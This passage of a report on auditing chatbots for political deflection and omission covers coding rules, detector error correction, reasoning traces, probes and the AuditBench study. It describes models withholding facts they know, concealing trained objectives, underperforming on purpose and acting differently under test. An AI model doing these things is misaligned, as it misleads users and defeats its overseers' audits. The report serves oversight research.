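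Anthropic's refusal measure covers more than apologies. *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, the technical description of the test, describes a grader that places each answer on a scale from literal compliance to unhelpful non-compliance, regardless of any caveats. A clear deflection could therefore count as a refusal, so the refusal rate is closer to a measure of how often the model fails to help.

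Even so, the grader can miss a deflection on one side of a pair. An appendix to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that when GPT-5 regraded a sample of the answers, it sometimes passed a pair as even-handed although one answer had failed to engage with the request. Such an answer might say only that the issue was complex and that people disagreed. Claude had marked these pairs as uneven.

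Other researchers have adopted the grading instructions. *Clash of Languages* (2026) uses them across several languages and subtracts one side's scores from the other's, which yields a gap for hedging as well as one for refusal: *Clash of Languages* (2026) treats a positive gap as a sign that the model was less forthcoming with arguments against a position than with arguments for it. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) reports these scores for five recent models:

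| Model | Even-handed pairs | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 90% | 1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90% | 3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 82% | 7% |
| Grok 4.3 | 53% | 10% |

Gemini refused eight times as often as GPT-5.5, but their even-handedness scores are almost the same. A user who saw only those scores would not know about the difference in refusals.

### When the gap misleads

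No model is a neutral reference for comparison. The US models that Pan and Xu tested rarely refused, but those that Liu and colleagues tested were also more reluctant to help with requests about China. If the reference model withholds the same things as the model under test, the comparison will show no difference. Models could easily share omissions because they learn from much of the same text. Using several reference models helps, but auditors still need an independent account of the facts.

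Two questions that differ by a single word may still differ in several ways that could affect a model's answer. Moving a protest from Osaka to Xi'an changes the country, the legal danger to the organiser, and how much the model's training data covers similar protests. Using invented towns removes the differences in background knowledge, but also the real place names that might trigger a restriction. Abboud and colleagues dealt with part of this problem by setting their scenarios in the future, so that a model could not reject one merely because the events had never happened. Some models still refused or disputed the scenario for only one of the two countries.

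Matched questions reveal no gap when a model deflects on both sides. Abboud and colleagues do not count a refusal or a disputed premise as unequal treatment if it occurs in both versions. In Anthropic's test, two equally vague essays are "similarly helpful" and so count as even-handed. These rules make sense for measuring fairness, but an auditor who relied on them would miss information withheld from both answers.

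A developer could close the gap by making the model less useful. In the example of 100 pairs, the model gave no help with 40 sensitive questions and 10 controls. If it also deflected 30 more controls, the no-help gap would fall from 30 points to zero without the model giving any more help on the sensitive questions. The gap can also close for good reasons. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* describes a training method that raised a model's even-handedness from 82% to 98% while its refusals fell from 4% to zero. To tell these cases apart, an auditor has to publish the no-help rate for each side along with the gap. Including some apolitical requests, as Liu and colleagues did, also helps, because a model that deflects those is probably vague about everything.

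## How should deflection and omission be coded and counted?

To calculate a no-help rate, an auditor must label every answer and count the labels. Coders, the people or programs that assign the labels, disagree most about answers that help only a little. Even a program that labels nearly every answer correctly can still produce a deflection count three times the true number.

### Coding one answer

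Suppose a user asks what happened at the imaginary Port Verrin protests and the chatbot replies: "In May, some residents raised concerns about a planned waste incinerator. The city offers several ways to comment on planning decisions, and officials encourage everyone to take part." One reader might call this an incomplete answer and another a deflection, so the auditor needs to set the coding rules before anyone reads the answers.

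The auditor starts by listing what a full answer must contain, using sources that don't depend on any model, such as news reports and court records. The coder then checks the reply against the list:

| What a full answer must contain | Does the reply contain it? |
|---|---|
| Residents marched for three days in May | No, because "raised concerns" does not tell the reader that anyone marched |
| The dispute was about a planned waste incinerator | Yes |
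| Police detained 41 people | No |
| One of them died in custody | No |
| The council dropped the plan in June | No |

Finally, the coder chooses one of four labels:

- refusal, if the reply openly declines and reports none of the events;
- deflection, if the reply does not decline but still reports none of the events;
- partial answer, which is an omission, if the reply reports at least one event but leaves out something on the list;
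- full answer, if the reply contains everything on the list.

The reply counts as a deflection because the user asked what happened, and the incinerator is what the dispute was about, not an event. If the rules had accepted any item on the list, the same reply would have been a partial answer and would not have counted toward the no-help rate. Auditors could reasonably choose either rule, but if they publish the marks for each item as well as the final labels, readers can apply the other rule and see how much the total changes.

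The rules also have to cover replies that come close to stating a fact, such as one that says police detained "dozens" of people. Falsehoods need a separate code, because a reply that says the council approved the incinerator makes a false claim as well as leaving out the true one.

When the user asks for help with a task, the list contains the parts of the task. For advice on a petition, these might be how to word the demand, how to collect signatures and where to deliver them. The coder should record which parts the reply supplied and, separately, whether it openly declined. Liu and colleagues used a single label for both, so they counted answers that only pointed to official channels as refusals.

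### Using other models as the reference

Writing a list by hand takes too long when an audit covers thousands of subjects. Noels and colleagues asked 14 models to "tell me about" 2,371 political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations and collected 156,486 answers. They looked for refusals and omissions in separate steps.

The researchers sorted refusals, which they treated as the main form of hard censorship, into three kinds. Error messages appear in the technical record of the request. Canned refusals are fixed notices, which the researchers found by looking for identical text in answers about different people. They found the remaining refusals with an evaluator model, which compared each answer with a Wikipedia summary and classified it as a description of the same person, a description of someone else or a refusal. Altogether, 3.3% of the answers were refusals.

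Another 8.8% of answers did not match the person in the question, and the researchers discarded them as hallucinations, meaning invented or mistaken content. This step could have removed some entirely off-topic replies, which the researchers' own definition counts as hard censorship. The discarded group is more than twice as large as the group of refusals, so even a modest share of deflections in it would noticeably raise the count of hard censorship. The evaluator also wrongly labelled an answer as a refusal when Gemini pointed out that there are two famous people called Michael Collins, an Irish revolutionary and an American astronaut.

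To find omissions, or soft censorship, a second evaluator read the remaining answers and judged whether each presented the person as advancing or harming norms from the UN's development goals, the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and a list of international crimes. Noels and colleagues had no independent account of what an answer should mention, so they used agreement among the models. For example, if at least 80% of the models that gave a valid description mentioned an accusation of war crimes, the researchers counted an omission for any model that left it out.

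Baidu's Wenxiaoyan model shows why an audit needs both measures. It seldom refused to discuss Chinese political figures but had a high rate of omissions about them. The evidence for that omission rate is thin, however. In the English answers about crimes, the models reached the 80% threshold for only 9 of the 57 figures born in China, so one person changes a model's omission rate by 11 percentage points. Wenxiaoyan also wrote shorter answers than most models, and Noels and colleagues did not adjust for length.

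The threshold can also hide the omissions that an auditor of Chinese-developed models wants to find. Three of the 14 models came from Chinese companies. If all three left out an accusation that the other 11 included, only 79% of the models would have mentioned it. That is just short of the threshold, so none of the three would count as having omitted it. Noels and colleagues point out the opposite risk, that a panel of mostly Western models may overstate how much non-Western models omit.

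Agreement among models is therefore better for screening a large number of subjects than for settling what any one answer should contain.

### A detector for sanitised text

Another approach is to check whether an answer resembles censored writing, which doesn't require a list of facts. Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt (2025), in *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*, built a program called CensorshipDetector to do this for Chinese. They wanted to know whether US-made models had picked up Chinese censorship from sanitised text, the text left after a state has deleted or altered some material and writers have censored themselves.

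The researchers trained CensorshipDetector on two online encyclopedias. Baidu Baike, from which they collected 587,819 articles, has to follow Chinese censorship rules, while Chinese Wikipedia does not and is blocked in China. CensorshipDetector told their articles apart with 99.98% accuracy, but it might have done so by learning each encyclopedia's house style, so the researchers also tested it on news. It classed 93% of 3,007 articles from Chinese state media as sanitised and 87% of 2,032 articles from the Chinese edition of the *New York Times* as unsanitised, for an overall accuracy of 91%. The drop suggests that house style explained some of the 99.98%. It may explain some of the 91% too, since state media and the *New York Times* differ in more than censorship.

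Ahmed and colleagues then asked seven models about 1,147 sensitive subjects, including censored keywords and the names of political prisoners. They asked each question ten times in Simplified characters, used in mainland China, and ten times in Traditional characters, used in Taiwan and Hong Kong. The wording was the same in both scripts, so translation could not explain a difference in the answers. As a control, they asked about 491 ordinary nouns.

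ChatGPT's answers about Uyghurs are an example of what the researchers were looking for. In Simplified characters, it described farming, music and festivals and mentioned some tension with the Han majority, but in Traditional characters it described surveillance, camps and international condemnation.

CensorshipDetector flagged significantly more of the Simplified answers than the Traditional ones for GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.2. The result for Llama is doubtful because its answers about ordinary nouns also differed between the scripts. For the two Claude models, the program flagged almost none of the Simplified answers but a substantial share of the Traditional ones. Censored training text cannot easily explain that, so the program may be responding to something else in the writing.

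For an auditor of deflection, the main limitation is that CensorshipDetector flags answers that resemble sanitised text, whether or not they answer the question. It might miss a long digression about Port Verrin's regatta because the text looks nothing like Baidu Baike, and it might flag a complete answer written in official language. It could help an auditor decide which Chinese answers to read first, but the number of flags is not a count of deflections or omissions.

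### Detecting evasive politicians

Programs that detect when politicians evade questions come closer to what an auditor needs, because they compare the answer with the question. Television interviews provide many examples for training them. Earlier research found that politicians explicitly answer only 39% to 46% of the questions in these interviews, compared with 70% to 89% for other people.

Thomas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *SemEval-2026 Task 6*, report on a competition to build such programs. The training material came from 287 interviews with four US presidents between 2006 and 2023. Human annotators had sorted each answer into one of nine types, which the organisers grouped into three levels of clarity:

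| Level of clarity | Types of answer |
|---|---|
| Clear reply | Explicit answer |
| Ambivalent | Implied answer, overly general answer, partial answer, deflection, dodging |
| Clear non-reply | Declining to answer, claiming ignorance, asking for clarification |

The organisers scored each program from 0 to 1 using macro-F1. For each category, this measure combines the share of real cases that the program found with the share of its labels that were correct. It then averages the categories equally, so a program cannot score well by ignoring the rare ones. The best program scored 0.89 on the three levels but 0.68 on the nine types, where the median score was about 0.52.

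The five programs that best classified answers into the three levels of clarity all used large language models with elaborate instructions. The winner first identified the type of evasion and used that to determine the level of clarity. It then rechecked uncertain cases using examples of commonly confused types.

Neither score shows how well a program would separate deflections from partial answers in an audit. The 0.89 doesn't measure this, because both types count as ambivalent. The 0.68 does, but it also penalises mistakes that an auditor could ignore, such as confusing deflections with dodges. In the competition, a deflection acknowledges the question before moving away from it and a dodge never acknowledges it, but an auditor would count both as deflections.

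The scoring was also somewhat generous, because a program's label counted as correct if it matched either of two annotators' labels, and the final test had only 237 question-and-answer pairs. But the programs date from early 2026, and newer models may do better. Thomas and colleagues warn that programs trained on presidential interviews may not work as well in other countries or settings. An auditor would need to test any such program on chatbot answers before relying on it, because they are very different from interviews.

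### Agreement between coders

Human annotators also find some of these distinctions difficult. In *PolERo* (2026), a similar study of Romanian politicians, all three annotators agreed on the level of clarity for 87.2% of answers, but on the type of evasion for only 69.6%.

Raw percentages can be misleading, because coders who rarely use a label will agree most of the time by chance. Researchers therefore often report a statistic called kappa:

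kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. The Romanian annotators had a kappa of only 0.26 for telling deflection from dodging. An auditor would merge the two types, which removes that source of disagreement.

Overall kappa can be high even when reviewers agree on one category about as often as they would by chance. The two AI reviewers used by Liu and colleagues had a kappa of 0.93 on whether an English answer was a refusal, and 0.76 when they chose between full help, partial help and refusal. But they rarely agreed on which answers gave partial help. Their yes-or-no decisions on that label matched for 88% of answers, about what chance alone would have produced, so the label's kappa, calculated from the published counts, is only 0.01.

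An auditor should therefore report kappa for each category. When it is low, the coders can discuss the answers they disagreed about, rewrite the rules and test them on new answers. The item-by-item list should help, because it is easier to agree on whether an answer mentions a death in custody than on whether it is "partly helpful".

### Why an accurate detector can give the wrong total

Even a detector with good labels can miscount. King and colleagues give the example of a program that predicts peace between every pair of countries in every year since the Second World War. It would be right about 99.9% of the time but would count zero wars.

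King and colleagues faced the same problem when they estimated what share of 50c posts was cheerleading. They used a method called ReadMe, which compares the words in the whole collection with the words in each hand-coded category, then works out which mixture of categories would produce the overall pattern. It doesn't classify individual posts. They started with 200 hand-coded posts from the leaked archive, which they chose at random because the method assumes that the language in each category is the same in the hand-coded sample as in the whole collection.

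An auditor who uses a detector can correct its total. Suppose a detector catches 80% of deflections and wrongly flags 5% of other answers. The table shows its results for 10,000 answers at deflection rates of 2% and 23%, roughly the rates Liu and colleagues found in English and Chinese, respectively.

| | 2% are deflections | 23% are deflections |
|---|---|---|
| Real deflections | 200 | 2,300 |
| Deflections flagged (80%) | 160 | 1,840 |
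| Other answers flagged (5%) | 490 | 385 |
| Total flagged | 650 (6.5%) | 2,225 (22.25%) |
| Share of flags that are false | 75% | 17% |

In English, where deflection is rare, about three-quarters of the flags are false, and the flagged share is more than three times the true rate. In Chinese, where deflection is common, about one flag in six is false, and the flagged share is close to the true rate because the false flags nearly offset the missed deflections. An auditor who compared the two flagged shares would conclude that deflection was about three times as common in Chinese as in English, when it was more than 11 times as common.

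The detector labels 94.7% of the answers correctly in the first case and 91.6% in the second, but its total is further off in the first. A program that never flagged anything would be 98% accurate in that case.

The correction follows from where the flags come from. The detector flags some real deflections and some other answers, so:

flagged share = detection rate × true share + false-alarm rate × (1 − true share)

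Rearranging this gives the true share:

true share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

In the first case, the result is (6.5% − 5%) ÷ (80% − 5%) = 1.5 ÷ 75 = 2%. In the second, it is (22.25% − 5%) ÷ (80% − 5%) = 17.25 ÷ 75 = 23%. Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978, and medical researchers use it to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies it to language models that judge other models' answers.

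### When the correction fails

The formula needs the detector's two error rates, which the auditor has to estimate from answers that people have coded by hand. When deflection is rare, a small mistake in the false-alarm rate has a large effect:

| Assumed false-alarm rate | True share if 6.5% are flagged | True share if 22.25% are flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 3.3% | 24.0% |
| 5% | 2.0% | 23.0% |
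| 6% | 0.7% | 22.0% |
| 7% | below zero | 20.9% |

*A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) explains that the formula produces a negative share, which is impossible, whenever the flagged share is lower than the assumed false-alarm rate. An auditor who gets a negative share should conclude that the detector cannot measure so low a rate, not that the model never deflects.

Estimating the detector's false-alarm rate precisely takes a lot of hand coding. If coders check 200 answers that are not deflections and the detector wrongly flags 5% of them, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points. Reducing it to 1 point takes about 1,800 answers. When deflections are rare, it may be better to hand-code a random sample and not use the detector. If 2% of 1,000 sampled answers are deflections, the margin of error is about 0.9 points.

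*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the correction also becomes unstable when the detection rate is close to the false-alarm rate. If a detector flagged 30% of deflections and 20% of other answers, an error of one point in the flagged share would change the estimate by ten points. The paper also considers a method that starts from the hand-coded rate. Suppose that coders find deflections in 3% of a random sample, and that the detector flags 7.5% of the sample but only 6.5% of all answers. The sample seems to contain slightly too many deflections, so the method lowers the 3%. At full strength, it would subtract the whole one-point difference, giving 2%, but the method uses the strength that makes the estimate most precise.

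A detector's error rates on one kind of answer may not apply to another. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) corrected a judge model's results for pairs of human-written reviews with error rates from other pairs, and called this a "plausible but untested assumption". An auditor who checks a detector on English answers and then uses it on Chinese ones makes a similar assumption. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) recommends using the same random procedure to choose answers for hand checking and for the main count.

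This is especially important for the gap between matched questions. If the detector's error rates are the same for both sets of questions, the false alarms cancel out. *Beyond survivorship bias* (2026), a paper about drug discovery, shows that the measured gap then equals the true gap multiplied by the difference between the detection rate and the false-alarm rate. With the detector above, a true gap of 21 points would be measured as 15.75 points, too small but in the right direction.

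If a detector's error rates differ between languages, it can show a gap in deflection where none exists. Suppose a model deflects 2% of questions in both English and Chinese, but official-sounding phrases raise the detector's false-alarm rate from 5% in English to 15% in Chinese. The detector would flag 6.5% of the English answers and 16.3% of the Chinese ones. An auditor who had checked the detector only in English would report the gap of almost ten points as real.

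### Judges with the same blind spots

Most large audits use a language model as the judge, and the judge can miss an omission for the same reason the tested model made it. If neither model's training text mentioned the death in custody at Port Verrin, the judge would not flag an answer that left it out. Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem, since their scoring models were trained on text similar to that used to train the models they tested.

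Adding a second judge from another developer offers some protection against the quirks of a single judge. Yang and colleagues scored 21,708 answers about images with both Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. In both judges' scores, all nine tested models described images in a more state-aligned way when the question was in Chinese, so a quirk of one judge is unlikely to explain the result. But two judges can still miss the same fact, just as two reference models can.

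Giving the judge the list of required facts reduces the problem, because the judge then only has to check whether each fact appears. The auditor can test this by deleting a fact from some complete answers and counting how many deletions the judge finds. Thomas and colleagues tested their human annotators in a similar way, slipping in 31 question-and-answer pairs altered to suggest the wrong label, to make sure that the annotators were consulting the original interviews.

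Without such a test, a reassuring result may mean very little. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a judge model monitoring AI agents that handled transactions found only about a fifth of the known kinds of defect. On one set of conversations, it reported no defects. The paper concludes that when such a judge reports a rate of zero, the true rate is still unknown unless people have also checked some of the conversations.

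### Categories that come from guesses

Good coder agreement and a careful correction don't make an audit valid if it looks for the wrong thing. When King and colleagues tested their categories for social media posts, two coders agreed 93% of the time. The test posts came from the same collection that had led the researchers to the accused posts, which were unlike real 50c posts. The coders' agreement showed that they understood the categories, but not whether the posts came from the government.

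Coders should read a random sample of all the answers before they fix the categories, and keep an "other" category for answers that don't fit. Otherwise the audit may only catch the kinds of deflection the auditor expected. For example, if the auditor wrote a rule only for answers that recommend official channels, trained coders might apply it with an excellent kappa, but they would still miss a model that deflects by discussing the history of the city.

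Auditors should also read some of the answers that the detector passed. In the example where 23% of answers are deflections, the detector misses 460 of them, which is about 6% of the answers it passes. A sample of 300 passed answers would contain about 18 deflections, probably enough for auditors to notice a type nobody had thought of. If only 2% of answers were deflections, the sample would contain about one, so auditors would have to read many more.

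Checking only the flagged answers is quicker and shows how many flags are false, but it doesn't show how many deflections the detector missed. If the detector never flags a particular kind of deflection, the coders will never see it. The auditor will then overestimate the detection rate, and the corrected total will be too low.

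## What can an auditor learn from inside the model or its developer?

An auditor of a language model needs an equivalent of the leaked emails that King and colleagues used, either answers known to be deflections or direct evidence of why a model answered as it did. The possible sources, in order of the access they require, are the reasoning that some models write out before answering, the developer's instructions, the model's internal activity, and models that researchers have trained to hide something.

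### Comparing written reasoning with the answer

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and some services show these steps to users. If the reasoning discusses a protest that the answer leaves out, the omission cannot be due to a lack of information.

Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, used this comparison to audit DeepSeek-R1. In February and March 2025 they asked the model, in Chinese, to comment on 646 topics from an archive of articles censored on the Chinese internet, kept by the news organisation China Digital Times. For comparison they added 20 topics unrelated to China, such as the death of Queen Elizabeth II and the blockage of the Suez Canal.

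They split each topic into words, then counted how many of those words appeared in the reasoning and in the answer:

relevance score = topic words in the answer ÷ topic words in the reasoning × 100

A score of 0 means that the reasoning used at least one of the topic's words and the answer used none. DeepSeek-R1 openly refused only 12 of the 646 topics (1.9%), returning an error message for four and no text for eight. Another 72 topics (11.1%) scored 0. An audit that counted only refusals would therefore have missed 72 of the 84 cases that Qiu and colleagues classed as censorship. They describe the 11.1% as a share of the topics that received a reply, but it is a share of all 646. The share of the 634 topics that received a reply is 11.4%.

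None of the 20 comparison topics scored 0. That alone is weak evidence, because a model that dropped the words at the same rate on every subject would still produce no scores of 0 in 20 topics about one time in ten. The full range of scores is stronger evidence, since the sensitive topics scored significantly lower overall.

The word count is also a crude measure of deflection. The invented answer about Port Verrin's regatta would score above 0 because it repeats the city's name, and a frank answer that used synonyms might score 0. The real deflection rate could therefore be higher or lower than 11.1%.

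Qiu and colleagues then tried to estimate what the answers would have contained without suppression. They gave DeepSeek-R1's reasoning to a related model, DeepSeek-V3, and treated its reply as the expected answer. On specific events, the real answers used words such as "transparency", "media" and "oversight" less often than the expected answers did. But DeepSeek-V3 may have reviewed the reasoning as a piece of writing, which would explain why "comment", "objective", "suggestion" and "improve" were also among the words most often missing from the real answers.

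### When the reasoning misleads

Models also leave parts of their reasoning out of their answers to non-political questions. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, gave 12 reasoning models multiple-choice questions with misleading hints, such as a professor's supposed opinion. In 55.4% of the 10,506 cases where a model followed the hint, words related to the hint appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer. The rate ranged from 19.6% for one Qwen model to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash, and was 23.7% for DeepSeek-R1. An auditor who found a model leaving parts of its reasoning out of its political answers would need to know how often it does the same on other questions.

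The reasoning may also omit the real cause of an answer. In 11.8% of Young's cases, neither the reasoning nor the answer contained any of the keywords Young searched for. That search was lenient, because it counted any use of words such as "source" or "pattern". Stricter tests find more omissions. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites earlier work in which reasoning models acknowledged relying on a hint less than 20% of the time.

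Sometimes the reasoning and the answer are slanted in the same way. When *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* tested DeepSeek-R1 on Taiwan's sovereignty, the model failed all ten questions in both Chinese and English. Its reasoning included "we must accurately convey the core position of the One China principle". An auditor comparing the reasoning with the answer would find little difference, but would see a likely explanation for the answer in the reasoning itself.

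In other cases there is no reasoning to compare. Cyberey and Evans (2025), in *Steering the CensorShip*, tested three smaller models that had learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1. They used 1,455 prompts on subjects that the Chinese Communist Party would probably find objectionable, and found that the models often skipped the reasoning step:

| Model size (parameters) | Used a refusal phrase | Skipped the reasoning | Skipped the reasoning without a refusal phrase |
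|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 25% | 60% | 35% |
| 7 billion | 32% | 75% | 44% |
| 32 billion | 44% | 75% | 33% |

The models skipped the reasoning for at most about 5% of harmful prompts and 3% of harmless ones. Cyberey and Evans call this pattern "thought suppression" and found that the answers in the last column often followed the government's position. For these models, missing reasoning is a useful warning sign. But the percentages do not describe ordinary political questions, because one of the two prompt sets consists of prompts that an earlier Qwen model refused.

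Many commercial products do not give auditors this evidence. Cyberey and Evans note that OpenAI hid the raw reasoning of its o1 model and showed users a summary. If a fact is missing from the summary, an auditor cannot tell whether the model never mentioned it in its reasoning or the summary left it out.

### What a developer's instructions can show

In February 2025, users of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, found a new instruction in its system prompt to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Fortune (2025) reported that Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, confirmed the change. He said an employee had made it without asking for approval, and the company had reversed it after users pointed it out.

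According to The Decoder (2025), the line was part of Grok's search instructions. It restricted which sources Grok could use but did not tell it to refuse any question. If Grok had followed the instruction, users would have received fluent answers with some of the evidence missing, and a count of refusals would have shown nothing unusual.

Grok did not always follow the instruction. Euronews (2025) describes an archived conversation in which a user asked for the biggest spreader of disinformation on X and for the instructions behind the answer. Grok disclosed the instruction but still called Musk "a notable contender". After xAI removed the instruction, Grok named him without hedging. Yet Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* describes Grok as having been briefly blocked from naming either man. A few conversations are not enough to show how much the instruction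 changed the answers, which would have required asking the same questions many times with and without it.

A confirmed system prompt proves what someone at the company asked for on a particular date, but not what the model did. It also doesn't show what the model learned in training or what separate filters remove. The instructions a model recites may be made up, which is why xAI's confirmation was important.

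Users noticed the change because xAI lets them see Grok's system prompt, unlike companies that The Independent's *Elon Musk’s Grok AI was specifically instructed not to say he spread* calls "more closed." xAI changed the prompt again in July 2025. *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported that the new prompt instructed Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased. An auditor who saved dated copies of a prompt could put the same questions to the model before and after each change.

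Auditors can test a detector on redirecting answers whose cause is known, even if that cause is a harmless instruction. For example, Anthropic's public instruction to send users who ask about prices to a web page produces such answers. A detector that misses them will probably miss subtler ones too.

### Signals inside the model

Anyone who has a model's weights can examine its activations as well as its text. Activations are the long lists of numbers that the model's layers produce as it processes a prompt. Researchers can compare the activations for two kinds of prompt, such as those the model refuses and those it answers, and look for a pattern that separates them. A probe is a small program that measures how strongly a new prompt or answer shows such a pattern.

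Cyberey and Evans looked for a pattern of this kind in eight open models. They sampled the beginnings of each model's replies and used typical phrases to score every prompt from −1 (full compliance) to 1 (full refusal). The internal pattern matched these scores reasonably well. When they made the pattern stronger or weaker, the models refused more or less often, so it was not just a by-product of refusal. But because the scores depended on typical phrases, a detector based on the pattern could miss the same deflections that a keyword search misses.

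They found a separate signal for skipped reasoning in one of the models that imitate DeepSeek-R1. When they weakened it, the model listed reasons why the Tiananmen Square protests are a taboo subject in China, including government censorship. So the model must have had at least some of the information it normally withheld.

A probe can classify all its training prompts correctly and still reveal very little. Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, trained probes on nine open models to separate 24 politically sensitive prompts from 24 matched controls. The probes were 100% accurate on the prompts used in training, but so were probes trained to separate food from technology. A probe could also match all 48 labels after Frank shuffled them at random, because each prompt is represented by thousands of numbers, and with only 48 prompts, a probe can nearly always find some pattern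 that fits.

A better test is to leave one topic, such as Tibet, out of the training and see whether the probe recognises it as sensitive. Frank's probes passed this test with 94% to 100% accuracy, while shuffled labels gave about 50% in a similar test. The models therefore do represent political sensitivity as a general category. But the probe results did not predict how the models answered sensitive questions in Chinese:

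| Model | Probe accuracy on a left-out topic | Accurate answers | Official framing | Evasive answers | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99% | 3% | 94% | 12% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (7B version) | 94% | 0% | 78% | 41% | 0% |
| GLM-4-9B | 95% | 88% | 0% | 3% | 12% |
| Phi-4-mini (Microsoft) | 99% | 34% | 9% | 59% | 0% |

Human coders labelled 32 answers from each model and could give an answer more than one label. They agreed perfectly on refusals but only modestly on evasion (kappa 0.40). GLM-4 usually answered accurately and Qwen2.5 almost never did, although the probes detected political sensitivity in both. An internal sign that a model recognises a sensitive subject is therefore not evidence that it withholds anything.

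Frank also removed the political signal and concludes that this eliminated censorship and produced accurate answers in three of the four models tested. But in the published counts for those three models, accurate answers rose only from 15 to 17 out of 32, and evasive ones fell only from six to four. In the fourth model, Qwen3-8B, the removal damaged the model's grasp of the subject, and it described events such as Pearl Harbor when asked about Tiananmen. An auditor who saw only those answers might wrongly conclude that the model had never learned the facts.

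Frank's comparison of Qwen models suggests why refusal counts can mislead. Qwen3-8B refused four of 16 sensitive questions in Chinese, while two newer Qwen3.5 models refused none. Over the same period, the average score for pro-government slant rose from 4.83 to the maximum of 5. Sixteen questions are too few to establish a trend, and the AI judge that gave the scores tended to overcount evasion. In a separate set of 96 answers, it labelled 43 as evasive, and a human coder agreed on only 14 of those.

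Other internal tests check whether a model has the information at all. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) adapts a forensic method in which an examiner shows a suspect the true detail of a crime among plausible decoys. The model receives a question with several possible answers, and a probe identifies which one the model recognises as correct. Across eight models, the probe found the right answer 70% to 87% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Accuracy stayed high when models concealed the answer, and fell to the level seen on unfamiliar questions after training had removed the knowledge.

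For the Port Verrin protests, the auditor could offer the model several arrest counts and see whether it recognised the correct one, 41. The auditor would need to know the correct number already and have examples of real ignorance for comparison. Such examples are hard to find because nobody can be sure what a model learned in training. *The Geometry of Ignorance* (2026) creates them by using invented subjects that no training text could have described.

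All these methods test for political behaviour that the auditor already suspects. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) instead searches for differences between models without choosing a subject in advance. It found a feature linked to alignment with the Chinese government in both DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3. This kind of search could help auditors find behaviour they did not expect.

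### Models with known secrets

Researchers can create ground truth by training a model to hide something and then asking others to find it. In 2025, Anthropic researchers trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers and to conceal that objective. They then asked four teams to investigate the model without telling them what to look for. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. Such an exercise shows that an audit can succeed, but researchers can't repeat it with the same people once they know the answer.

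Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built 56 models and had an AI agent investigate them. Each model has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and was trained not to admit it. The agent questions a model and makes ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. It found the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts when it could only chat, and in 58.0% with the best extra tool, which generated many varied prompts. Tools that examined the model's internal activity did less well. On the models with the most resistant training, the average success rate was 22.2%.

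Some of the models withhold information when a user might harm animals. This was the behaviour closest to deflection and among the easiest to find, and the agent identified it in 60 of 64 attempts by chatting alone. But an attempt counted as a success if at least one of the agent's ten guesses was correct. A real auditor who made nine false accusations for each correct one would have little credibility.

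Newer tools have improved on these results. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) describes an add-on that trains models to report their own learned behaviours. It raised the agent's success rate to 59%, against 53% for the next-best tool in the same test. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) adjusts the models' internal activity and reports 83% to 91% on two groups of them. However, *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) found that when the add-on fails to detect the real behaviour, it reports a false one more than 95% of the time, which could easily mislead an auditor who did not already know the answer.

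The supposed ground truth can also be wrong. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 of the AuditBench models before using them. Only seven showed their documented behaviour in more than half of the relevant tests and clearly more often than an ordinary model.

Even reliable test models may be too easy to audit. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a method that uses a model's internal activity to rank prompts by how likely they are to involve hidden behaviour. On a scale from 0 to 1, the method scored 0.94 for a model trained to underperform on purpose, but only 0.54 for censorship in Qwen2.5 and 0.21 for censorship in DeepSeek. Random ranking would score about 0.16. Detection rates measured on deliberately planted behaviour may therefore be far too optimistic for real hidden behaviour,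 especially if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test.

Censored models offer a more realistic test. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) compiled 90 questions on 12 subjects, including Falun Gong and the treatment of Uyghurs, with more than 1,500 facts that answers could contain. For each fact, a judge model recorded whether an answer mentioned it, contradicted it or left it out. This method distinguishes false claims from omissions, which a single accuracy score would combine. The facts came from a US-developed model's answers, so the list may share that model's gaps. The researchers also selected questions that Qwen3 tended to get wrong, so the results do not show how often it censors political questions in general.

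In ten attempts at each question, one Qwen3 model revealed 26% of the facts. After further training on examples of honesty unrelated to the censored subjects, it revealed 73%. The model could not have learned those facts from the examples, so it must have had many of them already. No method the researchers tried eliminated false answers.

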